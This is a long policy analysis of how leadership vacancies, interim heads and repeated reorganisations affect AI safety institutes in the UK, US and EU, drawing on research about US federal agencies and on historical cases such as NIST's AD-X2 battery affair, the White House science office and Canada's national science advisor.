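The best evidence of the institute's new position is a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The letter's web page lists both de Zoete and Burnikell as directors, which suggests that they share more of the leadership than their job titles indicate. On 30 November the prime minister's office published the letter on the government website, and Burnham quoted from it to a parliamentary committee.

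*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the institute believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute also found no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham argued in the letter for an international agreement on AI when Britain hosts the G-20 summit in 2027.

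Prime Minister Burnham read the institute's advice to Parliament within a day of the institute sending it, which happens to few technical bodies. He also repeated its statement that it was "highly uncertain", and his office published the whole letter, so anyone could check whether he had quoted it fairly. That is a good standard for handling scientific advice at the centre of government.

The letter supported a warning about AI that Burnham wanted to give. The arrangement will face a harder test when the institute's findings are inconvenient for him. If the institute found that a favoured investor's model was unsafe, or that an agreement he had negotiated was not working, its directors would have to tell him, their own boss, and then ask his office for permission to publish. The old arrangement put a department between the institute and the prime minister, which slowed advice but gave the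 prime minister less direct control over it.

Even with access to the prime minister, the institute still depends on companies for access to unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judged the institute highly effective over its first three years but warned that its access to these models was under threat. Proposals to give the institute a statutory basis would have to address that threat.

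### A vacancy that spread to the international network

Elizabeth Kelly's resignation from the US centre in February 2025 also left the international network of AI safety institutes without a chair, although the United States remained the chairing country. THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair* reports that the members chose Ilott during a machine-learning conference in Vancouver in July, to begin in November.

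The network therefore went more than five months without an elected successor, and about nine months before the new chair's term was due to start. Its members could still run joint tests and write technical advice, so the gap may have had little practical effect. But the United States had founded the network, and another country's director volunteered to lead it while the American post was empty. The change of government probably mattered too, because the new administration was sceptical of foreign AI regulation and might have given up the chair anyway.

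Ilott then left his post as the institute's director in August, a month after he was elected chair. Electing a named person as chair leaves the position vulnerable to such departures. If the members had given the chair to an institute, whoever was running it could have taken over automatically.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office, unlike the British and American bodies, enforces a law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes the European Commission responsible for supervising developers of general-purpose AI models, and the Commission gives that work to the office. The office belongs to the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, so its head answers to a director-general, who answers to a commissioner.

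Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and impose fines of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. They belong to the Commission as an institution, so they don't lapse when an official resigns, and developers are still legally required to cooperate while the post is empty.

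Legal powers should make the office less dependent on one person than an institute that relies on companies' goodwill. But the office still needs experts to judge whether a developer's safety tests were good enough, and a company with a large scientific staff can challenge a weak judgement. If the post of lead scientific adviser or head of the safety unit were vacant, the Commission would keep its powers but might hesitate to use them. This argument is based on the design of the law, because the comparison here doesn't cover how long the office took to fill those two posts.

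### Hosts of other national institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, many of which had British help. The table lists the host that each of seven governments first chose for its institute. It doesn't cover current heads, vacancies or later moves, so it isn't evidence that these bodies have had stable leadership.

| Country | Set up or announced | Original host |
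|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry ministry |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| India | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and IT ministry |
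| France | January 2025 | Network of existing bodies, steered by the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry |
| Australia | November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |

Canada and Australia put their institutes inside ministries, as Britain did, so a new prime minister who rearranges departments could move them too. Japan, Singapore and South Korea placed theirs in organisations that already had their own management and staff, so a change of ministry would probably disrupt the testers less, although the host organisation could still change their budget or priorities.

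### Interim heads with and without money

Only the UK and the US have documented interim periods, and the two cases differ in much more than budget. The UK institute had £66 million a year, a full-time interim director and a government that wanted it to succeed. The US centre had a small fraction of that budget and no publicly named head for most of its first vacancy. Since July 2026, its acting director has also been running all of NIST.

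Both bodies kept testing and signing agreements with companies. This is reasonable evidence that an AI institute can function for a year or so without a permanent director, at least if its scientists stay. The well-funded one produced far more, but it already had more staff before its interim period, so its larger output is weak evidence of how well it coped.

Money probably helps most by reducing what an interim head has to achieve. Beaumont could take over a funded programme and keep it going. The head of an institute with little funding has to persuade a department or legislature to provide more, and someone who may leave in a few months is poorly placed to do that. The American record fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a permanent director might also have failed to raise the budget.

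Whether an institute could publish seems to have depended more on political support than on money or the director's status. British ministers let their institute publish results on American models under an interim director, while American officials halted the US centre's reports even though its director at the time was not described as temporary. A larger budget would not have protected the centre from that order.

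Both institutes also moved closer to the head of government in 2026. Britain announced the transfer within days of the change of prime minister and moved the whole institute. In the United States, the news came from unnamed officials who described informal requests, while NIST remained formally responsible. A British company or member of Parliament can find out who is accountable for the institute, despite its out-of-date website, while their American counterparts have to rely on press reports.

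These explanations would be easier to separate with evidence from a poorly funded institute that had a full-time interim head and firm political support, or from a well-funded one whose government had turned against it. Until such cases are documented, the British experience is best read as showing what is possible under favourable conditions.

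## What does research say about empty posts and repeated reorganisation?

Two AI institutes are too few to separate the effect of an empty post from the effects of money and politics. Political scientists comparing dozens of US agencies have found that officials rate an agency's performance lower the longer its top post has been vacant. The estimated drop for a year's vacancy is small to moderate, and part of it may reflect political neglect that caused both the vacancy and the poor performance. The evidence on reorganisation is thinner, consisting mainly of rough British cost estimates and some Belgian studies.

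### How much worse do agencies with vacancies perform?

At any given time, at least 30% of leadership jobs in US Cabinet departments have no confirmed holder, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024).

The main study is Piper and Lewis's *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (2022). They counted the months that 77 agencies whose heads need Senate confirmation each went without a confirmed head between January 2017 and June 2020, including months when an acting head filled the post. The average was 17 months out of a possible 42. They measured performance with a 2020 survey in which senior civil servants and political appointees rated, from 1 to 5, how well their own agency carried out its mission.

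For each year that the top post was vacant, an agency's average rating was 0.07 to 0.13 points lower, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. The standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how much agencies differ, was 0.49, so a year's vacancy was associated with a drop of 0.14 to 0.27 standard deviations. A vacancy lasting all 42 months was associated with a drop of 0.25 to 0.46 points. The paper's summary gives this as about one standard deviation, which is the top of the range.

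Vacancy length is a weak predictor of any one agency's performance. On its own, it accounted for only 3% of the variation in the study's ratings. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, a statistics office in the Commerce Department, had no confirmed head for about two years but still received one of the highest ratings.

Piper and Lewis also separated vacancy from turnover. Under Trump, the Department of Veterans Affairs had four secretaries, confirmed or acting, but the post was vacant for only about four months. The workplace safety agency had a single acting head and no confirmed one for the whole term. Once they accounted for vacancy length, the number of leadership changes had no clear effect on ratings.

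### Why might a vacancy do harm?

Acting heads in the study served 10 to 11 months on average, and the most common stay was about three months. Confirmed heads averaged 21 to 22 months. A head who expects to leave soon has little reason to start a project that takes years. Staff may also hold back, because the next head could drop whatever they begin. Politicians and other agencies may prefer to wait until they know who they will be dealing with.

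For years, the US government's personnel office had processed federal retirement claims by hand, which produced long backlogs. Kathleen McGettigan, an experienced career official, ran the office as acting director for about six months in 2021. She could keep it working, but automating the claims would have required hundreds of agencies to cooperate over a much longer period. An AI institute's acting head would face a similar problem with a multi-year research programme or a new secure testing facility.

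Piper and Lewis tested these explanations with other questions from the same survey, with answers on a scale from 0 to 4.

| What officials assessed | Estimated change per year of vacancy | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agency is investing now for future success | −0.11 | Yes |
| Their own satisfaction with the agency | −0.12 | Yes |
| Whether the agency has a sense of urgency | −0.03 to −0.05 | No |
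| Political appointees' efforts to get the agency what it needs | −0.20 | Yes |
| Congressional committees' efforts to do so | −0.11 | Yes |
| The White House's efforts to do so | −0.08 | No |

The largest drop was in political appointees' efforts on the agency's behalf. This fits the idea that a vacancy leaves an agency without someone to fight for its budget and priorities. The answers on investment and satisfaction support the explanations based on short horizons and low morale. The idea that staff stop trying has less support, since the change in urgency could be due to chance. The table doesn't measure resignations or how long decisions took. A weakness of the method is that officials who were unhappy with their agency may have marked it down on every question.

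### What did officials in other agencies think?

Officials may rate their own agency too favourably. To address this, *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025) used a different part of the same survey, in which officials rated other agencies, mainly the ones they worked with most. The analysis covered 125 agencies and adjusted for differences in how generously officials rated.

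The result was similar, with each year of vacancy associated with a rating 0.14 to 0.17 points lower, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Party loyalty doesn't seem to explain this. Republican and Democratic officials broadly agreed on which agencies performed well, and leaving out the agencies they disagreed on most made the estimated effect slightly larger.

That yearly figure is based on the assumption that every month of a vacancy does equal harm. When Richardson and colleagues dropped this assumption, they found that most of the harm came early. For agencies with their own Senate-confirmed head, the published coefficients imply a drop of about 0.37 points in the first year (almost half a standard deviation), 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third.

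A possible reason is that people adjust. If everyone stops expecting a replacement, an acting head can plan further ahead and outsiders may start to treat that person as permanent. This probably applies less to the US centre, where people had reason to keep waiting because the Commerce Department had said in July 2026 that a new director was only weeks away.

In this study, agencies that had gone through more heads got slightly better ratings than others with equally long vacancies. Changing the head more often is unlikely to be the cause. Presidents may take more trouble to refill posts in agencies they care about, and those agencies may do better for other reasons.

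The second study is a useful check on the first, but the two are not independent because both rely on the same survey, taken in the middle of the pandemic and under one president. Only 1,485 of the 16,232 officials invited completed it. The researchers weighted the answers or checked for non-response bias, but neither step can fully make up for so many missing answers.

### Does it matter who is acting?

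An earlier study by one of the same researchers, *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007), found that federal programmes did better under permanent civil servants than under political appointees. This seems at first to point the other way, since it might suggest that an agency loses little when its appointed head leaves and a career deputy takes over.

Lewis used scores that the White House budget office had given to 614 programmes under President George W. Bush. Officials scored each programme out of 100 by answering 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about its purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half. Programmes under career managers averaged about 70, compared with 64 under Senate-confirmed appointees.

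After Lewis controlled for programme type, size and other differences, appointees' programmes scored five to six points lower, roughly the difference between the 90th and 95th percentiles. For appointees who had not needed Senate confirmation, the gap was about three points and could have been chance. This is relevant to the US centre because its director needs no Senate vote.

The managers' backgrounds help explain the gap. Career managers had been in post for an average of 38 months, compared with 20 for Senate-confirmed appointees, and 71% had worked in the same bureau before, compared with 25% of appointees. Lewis found that time in post and previous experience in the bureau were both associated with higher scores, but appointees' wider experience in business and other parts of government was not. Programmes whose heads served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, though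 only 7% of the programmes had such a head.

Programmes created under Democratic presidents scored about three and a half points lower, which suggests the Republican administration's policy preferences influenced the grading. When Lewis used the broad grades, such as "effective" or "adequate", instead of the scores out of 100, the difference between career managers and appointees was no longer clear in the full analysis. Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, later used scores for 1,016 programmes and found that those run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than others, so the type of appointee probably matters too.

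Lewis's results are compatible with the vacancy studies because Lewis compared permanent career managers with permanent appointees, while the later studies compared confirmed heads with whoever was standing in. A career official who steps in temporarily usually has the experience that Lewis found valuable, but doesn't expect to stay long. Piper and Lewis still found a link between vacancies and lower performance after accounting for whether the acting head was a career official or a political appointee. This is some evidence that being temporary is a disadvantage even for a well-qualified person.

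The Center for Effective Government, at the University of Chicago, similarly concludes that stand-ins generally hurt performance but sometimes bring expertise that an agency needs. Lewis's evidence suggests that the most useful stand-in would be someone who already knows the organisation, but Adam Beaumont and Arvind Raman were both new to the institutes they ran temporarily.

### Do vacancies cause poor performance, or the reverse?

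A struggling agency may find it hard to attract a good head. A president who dislikes an agency may leave its top post empty and also cut its budget. In either case, vacancies and poor performance would occur together even if the vacancies themselves did no damage.

To test this, Piper and Lewis checked whether agencies with weaker staff, as rated in a late 2014 survey under President Obama, went on to have longer vacancies under Trump. They tended to, but the difference could have been due to chance. The sample also had so few agencies that the test could easily have missed a real effect. Piper and Lewis then repeated their main analysis using only highly skilled agencies and those responsible for Trump's priorities, and got similar results.

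The link between vacancies and performance was much the same among agencies with a reputation for opposing the president's politics. This makes it less likely that the whole result came from deliberate neglect of a few disfavoured agencies, a possibility that Kinane's work on strategic vacancies raises.

The result is still fragile. Piper and Lewis calculated that if an unmeasured factor explained a little over 5% of the remaining variation in both vacancy length and performance, the estimate would no longer be clearly different from zero. The factor would have to explain about 26% of both to remove the estimated effect completely. A president's lack of interest in an agency could plausibly pass the lower threshold. The researchers advise caution about the size of the effect.

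Evidence from outside government is slightly reassuring. Bello-Gomez and Rutherford, in *Leaving the Pilot Seat Empty*, studied 230 changes of leader at US universities between 1993 and 2013 and found that neither performance nor size seemed to affect whether a vacancy followed. But universities choose their own leaders, so we can learn little from this about agencies that a president may want to weaken.

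The same problem affects any comparison of the US centre's record with and without a director. An administration that becomes worried about AI may appoint a director and send the centre more work in the same month. Anyone counting reports would then credit the director with an increase that came from political attention. A better test would compare the performance of many agencies, over several years, just before and after each top post became vacant, preferably when the head left for personal reasons.

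### What does a reorganisation cost?

The best-known British estimates of the cost of reorganising departments come from the Institute for Government's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010), by White and Dunleavy. Whitehall kept little information on these costs, so they built a model from interviews, annual reports and staffing figures. The model covers the costs of setting up the new department, bringing staff onto the same pay, and lost productivity.

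Creating the two departments treated as typical, one for energy and climate change and the other for innovation and universities, cost a little over £15 million each. Mergers of existing organisations could cost much more. The environment and farming department created in 2001 cost about £31 million: £6 million for setting up, £15 million for pay and £10 million in lost productivity. The Department for Work and Pensions, created the same year, cost about £173 million, of which £140 million was for pay.

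Pay was expensive for the new department because each ministry had set its own rates. The farming ministry's staff were among the lowest paid in Whitehall, and the environment staff who joined them were among the highest paid. The strikes that followed took up more than 16,000 working days, and the department agreed to raise the lower salaries over four years.

The productivity figures are much less certain, because White and Dunleavy did not measure them. They assumed, based on private-sector mergers, that a fifth of staff would lose a fifth of their productivity for ten months. That is 4% of the department's work during that period, or about 3.3% of its annual salary bill. They estimated a loss of £24 million for Work and Pensions, which had more than 122,000 employees. If this assumption covered all of them, their average salary would have been only about £6,000, so the calculation must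 have left out much of the workforce or used some further adjustment.

The think tank's 2019 follow-up, *Creating and dismantling government departments*, again put the starting cost at £15 million, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity. *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* (Johnstone, 2019) explained that the £34 million came from applying the same rule to salaries at the business and energy department created in 2016. This is a reasonable illustration, but it doesn't confirm the original assumption.

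After the Foreign Office merged with the international development department in 2020, staff engagement fell below the civil service average, according to the Institute for Government's guide to departmental reorganisations. Both departments had been above average before the government announced the merger. Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham's approach* reports that turnover nearly doubled among the merged department's Grade 6 officials, who rank just below the senior civil service. It also cites an official audit that put the merger's cost at £24.7 million or more. An official who helped create the business and energy department said it took about two years to work properly as one organisation.

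An AI institute that moves as a single unit, as the UK institute did in July 2026, should avoid most of the costs of a merger because its staff do not have to join another team or agree on a common pay scale. Even so, White and Dunleavy's rule gives an idea of the possible disruption. In an institute of 250 people, 50 would each lose a fifth of their output for ten months, or about eight person-years of work in total. For the US centre, with fewer than about 80 staff, the loss would be under three person-years. A loss that small would be hard to spot in a list of publications.

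A costly reorganisation can still succeed. Work and Pensions was by far the most expensive case, yet the officials White and Dunleavy interviewed rated it the most successful. Ministers had tested joint working in local offices from 1999 and planned the merger in detail. By contrast, the team creating the energy and climate department had one night to prepare. Ministers were arguing over their own future jobs during the preparation, which one participant called the worst experience of their career.

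### How long do the new arrangements last?

The Department for Work and Pensions still exists, but many other new departments did not last. Gordon Brown's innovation and universities department disappeared within two years. None of the three departments that Theresa May created in 2016 survived past February 2023. The science ministry that housed the UK institute lasted a little over three years. These prominent examples aren't a representative sample, so we can't infer a general survival rate from them.

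A British government can easily undo its own decisions about departments, because the prime minister can usually create or abolish one without asking Parliament. Of the reorganisations between 1979 and 2009 that White and Dunleavy examined, only the series that produced the Ministry of Justice needed a new law. In the United States, changing a whole department requires much broader agreement, but the Commerce Department can change the US centre's remit without a vote in Congress.

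### What happens when reorganisations keep coming?

An organisation may recover from one reorganisation but struggle if another begins before it has recovered. Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen (2017), in *More Reforms, Less Innovation?*, tested this idea on 45 public bodies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. They compared each body's history of structural reform with how far its culture encouraged innovation. Bodies that had gone through frequent reforms had less innovative cultures.

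Their explanation comes from threat rigidity, a theory in organisational psychology. When an organisation seems to be under threat, senior managers tend to take more decisions themselves and tighten control, for fear that a mistake will make things worse. Staff stick to familiar routines and avoid anything that might count against them when jobs are next reallocated. Managers may also have to win the trust of a new minister. Each reaction makes sense at the time, but together they leave little room for experiments.

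This matters for AI institutes because their methods go out of date quickly. Testers who avoid risks may keep using established questions after models have become too capable for them to be informative. The study is about culture, though, and an institute could become more cautious without producing fewer or worse reports. Reverse causation is possible here too, since governments may reorganise bodies they already consider slow and unimaginative.

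The researchers counted changes to a body's units, tasks, legal form or minister, so a new name alone would not count as a reform. By this definition, the UK institute has had at least two structural reforms since 2023, probably no fewer than the US centre. The number of reforms therefore does little to explain why the UK institute has published more.

Whether staff see a change as a threat may matter more than the number of changes. The British moves came with secure funding and support from ministers, whereas the American changes came around the same time as threatened dismissals and an order to stop publishing. The theory would predict more caution among staff at the US centre, but no public survey of them has tested this.

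Repeated reform could also reduce an institute's independence even if its formal powers stay the same. The University of Antwerp's list of the Belgian group's later work includes a 2020 paper, written with two other researchers, whose title states that repeated structural reform "leads to more attention to political signals". Paying attention to elected leaders is part of a public body's job, but staff at a testing institute who have learned to watch for signs of displeasure might soften or delay an awkward finding before any official asks them to.

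### Do these results apply to a few dozen specialists?

The agencies in Piper and Lewis's study averaged almost 34,000 employees, more than 400 times as many as the US centre. A few very large agencies raise that average, but even a typical federal agency has layers of managers that an AI institute does not. Lewis also advised caution in applying the programme results to smaller and less well-known agencies.

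The type of post also differs. Part of the argument about vacancies is that an acting head lacks the authority that a Senate-confirmed head gets from the backing of both the president and Congress. A permanent director of the US centre would have lacked it too, because the nearest Senate-confirmed post is the one above, the director of NIST.

Richardson and colleagues included some agencies in this position, where a permanent official runs the agency and the nearest Senate-confirmed post is higher up. Piper and Lewis excluded them, reasoning that such agencies keep their own leader even when the higher post is vacant. Neither study separately examined the US centre's situation in 2025, when both posts were vacant.

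An institute's small size could make a vacancy less or more harmful. A few dozen scientists who know one another can agree on the next test without much management. But if only two people understand biological risks and one leaves, the institute loses half its expertise in that field. Piper and Lewis found hints that vacancies do more harm in agencies with a higher proportion of professionals, though they had too few cases to be confident.

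A small institute also depends heavily on outside support, so the survey's finding that politicians do less for agencies with vacancies is a particular concern for the US centre. But the finding doesn't cover companies, and AI developers kept signing agreements with the centre during its long vacancy.

These studies can't show how much work the US centre lost in the fourteen months after Elizabeth Kelly left, because a drop of 0.1 points on a survey scale can't be converted into a number of missing evaluations. The finding about short time horizons is the most likely to hold in a small institute, since an acting head who may be gone in three months has the same reason to put off a three-year research programme whether the staff numbers 80 or 34,000.

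## What happened to older science advisory and standards bodies in the same position?

Older science bodies have fared very differently when they lost leaders or their reporting lines changed. NIST, the US centre's parent body, worked well under career deputies for nine to fifteen months at a time. The US Chemical Safety Board finished only one investigation in the year four of its five seats fell vacant. Canada's government moved its science adviser away from the prime minister and abolished the post within two years. A US commerce secretary forced out the head of what is now NIST over an unwelcome test result, then had to take him back.

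### The Bureau of Standards and a battery additive

The National Bureau of Standards, renamed NIST in 1988, tested products for other parts of government as a sideline. Its work for regulators cost $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05% of its budget, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's own history.

One of those products was AD-X2, a powder that the California businessman Jess Ritchie began selling in 1947. He claimed it could double or triple the life of a car battery. The bureau had told the public in 1931 that such additives did nothing useful, and in 1948 it refused to make an exception for AD-X2. Ritchie responded by organising a letter-writing campaign. By early 1952, 29 members of Congress had contacted the bureau about the powder, according to *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024), published in the American Physical Society's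 APS News.

Allen Astin, a physicist and the bureau's acting director, tried to settle the matter with a test whose procedure Ritchie had helped write. Staff treated a randomly chosen half of the batteries with AD-X2, and only Astin knew which ones. Experts, including some of Ritchie's own, inspected plates from ten batteries and could not tell the treated from the untreated. Ritchie rejected the result, saying the bureau had departed from his procedure. Astin had agreed to the test before he was confirmed as director on 30 May 1952, so his temporary status did not stop him from making a politically risky decision.

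After President Eisenhower's election, the bureau came under a commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, who had promised to help business and saw Ritchie as a small businessman whom a powerful agency was crushing. On 4 March 1953 Weeks's assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, ordered the bureau to stop giving the public information on battery additives. A department official told the bureau to burn its circular on the subject, but the department and the bureau settled on locking the copies away instead. The head of the bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data to make sure it survived.

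Three weeks later Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted him to resign. Astin did so because he thought the bureau could not do its job without the secretary's support. The request was lawful, since the director served at the president's pleasure, but no administration had ever asked a director to resign. On 31 March Weeks told a Senate committee that the bureau had not been objective enough because it ignored "the play of the market place". In April the department extended its control from a ban on one topic to much of the bureau's output by requiring advance approval for several series of publications.

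Many scientists and newspapers thought Weeks meant that results should suit the government. Scientific societies condemned the dismissal, and up to 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to leave. The head of the bureau's weapons work warned that the disruption could set back the country's guided-missile programme.

The decisive pressure probably came from the National Academy of Sciences. Weeks had promised the Senate an outside review of the bureau and new tests of AD-X2, and he needed eminent scientists to give them authority. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused to take on the battery review unless Astin stayed for the time being. Weeks gave way on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. *Acid Test* (Martin, 2025) attributes the scientists' success to their apolitical credentials rather than the power of the bomb. Bronk's role supports that, although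 the threat to the missile programme must have worried the administration too.

Astin then kept the title of director for four months but could not act officially. APS News places his full reinstatement after the Academy had upheld the battery tests, but NIST's history dates it to 22 August, ten weeks before the Academy's report. Weeks relied instead on a panel led by Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, which was studying the bureau's functions. Weeks had also asked the bureau's standing committee of outside advisers for a list of possible directors, and they unanimously urged him to keep Astin. In October the Academy reported that the bureau's battery testing was excellent and agreed that AD-X2 was without merit.

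Astin stayed until 1969, and Weeks became a strong supporter of the bureau. But regulators gave the bureau's findings less weight than scientists did. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order against Ritchie two days before Astin's reinstatement. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed a complaint about Ritchie's advertising in 1956, after its hearing examiner decided that satisfied customers' testimony counterbalanced the laboratory evidence. The Commerce Department apparently never lifted its ban on the battery publications.

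On the Kelly panel's advice, the government also transferred 2,000 of the bureau's staff to the armed forces in September 1953, along with all its work on guided missiles and proximity fuses. The panel thought weapons research had grown too large beside the bureau's other programmes, so the transfer might have happened even without the AD-X2 affair. The bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products. Through the US centre's reports on named companies' models, NIST has returned to something close to the product testing that led to the AD-X2 affair.

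### NIST under acting directors

NIST has since gone without a confirmed director several times. Willie May was acting director for eleven months until his confirmation in May 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Dr. Willie E. May, Under Secretary for Standards and Technology*. NIST again lacked a confirmed director in 2017 and in 2021–22. The best evidence on both periods comes from the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a panel of outside experts that reviews NIST every year.

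NIST had no confirmed director for nine months in 2017. Kent Rochford, the principal deputy, became acting director on 4 January, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Kent Rochford, Acting NIST Director and Acting Under Secretary of Commerce*, and Walter Copan was confirmed as director on 5 October. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) describes a difficult start to the year, with no new leadership, no science policy from the new administration and signs of coming budget cuts.

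NIST nevertheless drew up a ten-year research plan for its laboratories. Staff interviewed senior managers and former directors, held a two-day workshop in May, and had settled on four priorities by the committee's October meeting: engineering biology, the Internet of Things, artificial intelligence and quantum measurement. Most of this happened under Rochford, an acting head, although surveys of federal officials link vacancies to less investment in an agency's future. His budget was also stable, with laboratory funding of $690 million, the same as the year before, according to slides that NIST (2017) presented in May. The committee supported the priorities but warned that this was too little money to pursue them all properly.

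The next gap was longer. James Olthoff, another principal deputy, ran NIST from January 2021 until shortly before Laurie Locascio, whom the Senate confirmed on 7 April 2022, took over (NIST, 2022). NIST now calls Olthoff a former acting director, but at the time he gave his title in *NIST Update* as associate director "performing the Nonexclusive Duties of the NIST Director" (Olthoff, 2021), which indicates delegated powers.

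The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *2021 Annual Report* (2022) is very positive about these months. NIST published more than before, drafted reports on trust and bias in AI, and co-led a team in the consortium that completed the last 7% of the human genome. More than 6,000 employees and associates worked remotely with little disruption. The committee worried that programmes were stretched too thin, especially in cybersecurity, but blamed four years of flat budgets and did not mention the lack of a permanent director. The one task it left for the new director was to shape a "proactive approach" to the country's scientific priorities.

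The committee is not fully independent, since NIST's director appoints its members. The pandemic also makes the publication figures hard to interpret, because researchers who could not get into their laboratories may have spent the time writing up old results. Even so, two reports four years apart describe NIST as keeping its research going and, in 2017, planning well ahead.

The choice of acting director probably explains much of this. May, Rochford and Olthoff had all been associate director for laboratory programmes, the career post that oversees NIST's research and doubles as principal deputy, so they already knew the laboratories they were to run. But in the vacancy that began in December 2024, the acting role soon passed to a newcomer, Craig Burkhardt.

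### The White House science office

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Michael Kratsios now directs, advises the president and coordinates research across government. It had no director for 712 days, from President Trump's first inauguration in January 2017 until 2 January 2019. This was by far the longest vacancy since Congress created the office in 1976 (Behrens, 2019, *Senate Confirms OSTP Director, Several Other Science Nominations Expire*). Trump did not announce a nominee, the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier, until August 2018, after 558 days, so the Senate was responsible for only about a fifth of the vacancy.

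By July 2017 the office had shrunk to 35 staff, about a third of the number under President Obama (American Geosciences Institute, 2017). Its March staff list, which Broadly compared with Obama's, no longer included a chief technology officer or anyone with "climate" in their title, but the budget and administration division was intact. By August the office had lost most of its energy and environment staff, according to *Climate, energy jobs vanish at science office* (Marshall, 2017).

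These figures overstate the effect of the vacancy, because many White House staff leave whenever the president changes. A fairer comparison would be with the same office six months into earlier administrations. But a director normally recruits replacements for departing staff, and this office had no director.

Ted Wackler ran the Office of Science and Technology Policy as acting director. A year into Trump's term, the American Institute of Physics observed that temporary heads of science agencies could do little to start new initiatives or speak for the administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017) notes that in July 2017 the office could not supply an up-to-date organization chart and said its structure was "evolving and streamlining".

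Some work still went ahead. OSTP (2019) lists national strategies that the government released in 2018 on quantum science, advanced manufacturing, 5G and science education, and describes White House meetings on AI and quantum science. The list is the office's own publicity, but it shows that a science office could produce strategies without a director when the White House wanted them.

Trump also nominated nobody for the four associate director posts that the law allows. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of eminent outside experts, still existed on paper but was inactive. After Droegemeier's confirmation, the office discussed reviving it. Presidents since George H. W. Bush had used such a council to get scientific advice, so its inactivity removed one of the few ways to get that advice without a director.

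There is little evidence about trust in the office. Leading scientists widely praised Droegemeier's selection, and nobody in Congress openly opposed him, which suggests the office was still respected enough for people to want it filled. It is harder to tell whether officials elsewhere had stopped consulting it.

Droegemeier's appointment did not restore the office to what it had been under Obama. He did not receive the additional title of assistant to the president, which Obama's science adviser had held and which can bring better access. By 2019 the office had divisions for science, technology and national security, but not the separate environment and energy division it had under Obama. The administration's priorities explain that loss better than the vacancy does. A new director might have reversed a loss caused by the vacancy, and subjects the administration cared about, such as quantum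 science, did well both before and after the appointment.

### Canada's national science advisor

Canada's national science advisor post was never vacant. Prime Minister Paul Martin's Liberal government created it in 2004, and Arthur Carty held it until it ended. At first his office was in the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

In May 2006, under the new Conservative government of Stephen Harper, Canada's top civil servant announced that the office would move to Industry Canada. Research Money's *NSA moving from PCO to Industry Canada* reports that, officially, the Privy Council Office was shedding several units that did not directly serve the prime minister's core responsibilities. Carty formally kept his title and office.

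In practice, Carty lost most of his role after the move. Physics Today's *Canada abolishes science adviser post* (2008) reports his account that he had no access to the highest levels of government in the following two years, and that the government did not ask for his advice. In October 2007, officials told him that they would close the office early the next year. He decided to retire only after hearing this, according to his statement quoted in Research Money's *Arthur Carty critical of government decision to eliminate national science advisor position*.

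The move was probably not the only cause. Carty acknowledged that a lack of access had frustrated him even before it. At a parliamentary hearing on the closure in March 2008, the committee's Conservative chair, James Rajotte, said that the office had lacked proper funding from the start. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Rajotte described the closure as a deliberate merger of the office's role with those of two advisory committees in a new body under Howard Alper. This defence is reasonable if the aim was to get advice on science policy, but a committee that meets periodically cannot easily replace a full-time adviser who can ring the prime minister's staff during a crisis.

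The office closed at the end of that month despite the hearing. Research Money's *Government closes Office of the National Science Advisor* noted that Canada would be one of the few advanced industrial countries without a national science adviser or chief scientist. The gap lasted nine and a half years, until Justin Trudeau's Liberal government appointed the medical researcher Mona Nemer as chief science advisor in September 2017. Her post reported to both the prime minister and the science minister. This restored the direct line to the prime minister that Carty had lost, but too late to preserve his staff or their working relationships.

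### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates serious chemical accidents and recommends improvements. Like most AI institutes, it cannot force companies to follow its advice. The law provides for five members, including a chair. The chair resigned in June 2018, leaving three members and no permanent successor, as Safety+Health's *EPA OIG report pinpoints CSB's top management challenges* reported. More members left, and from May 2020 the new chair, Katherine Lemos, was the only one. The Trump administration had also repeatedly tried to eliminate the board.

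In November 2021 the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who also audits the Chemical Safety Board, warned that one person was attempting the work of five. Safety+Health's *Short staffing 'continues to be the biggest risk' to Chemical Safety Board* reports that the inspector general still considered the empty seats the biggest risk to the board's operations. Two more members, Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson, joined in early 2022.

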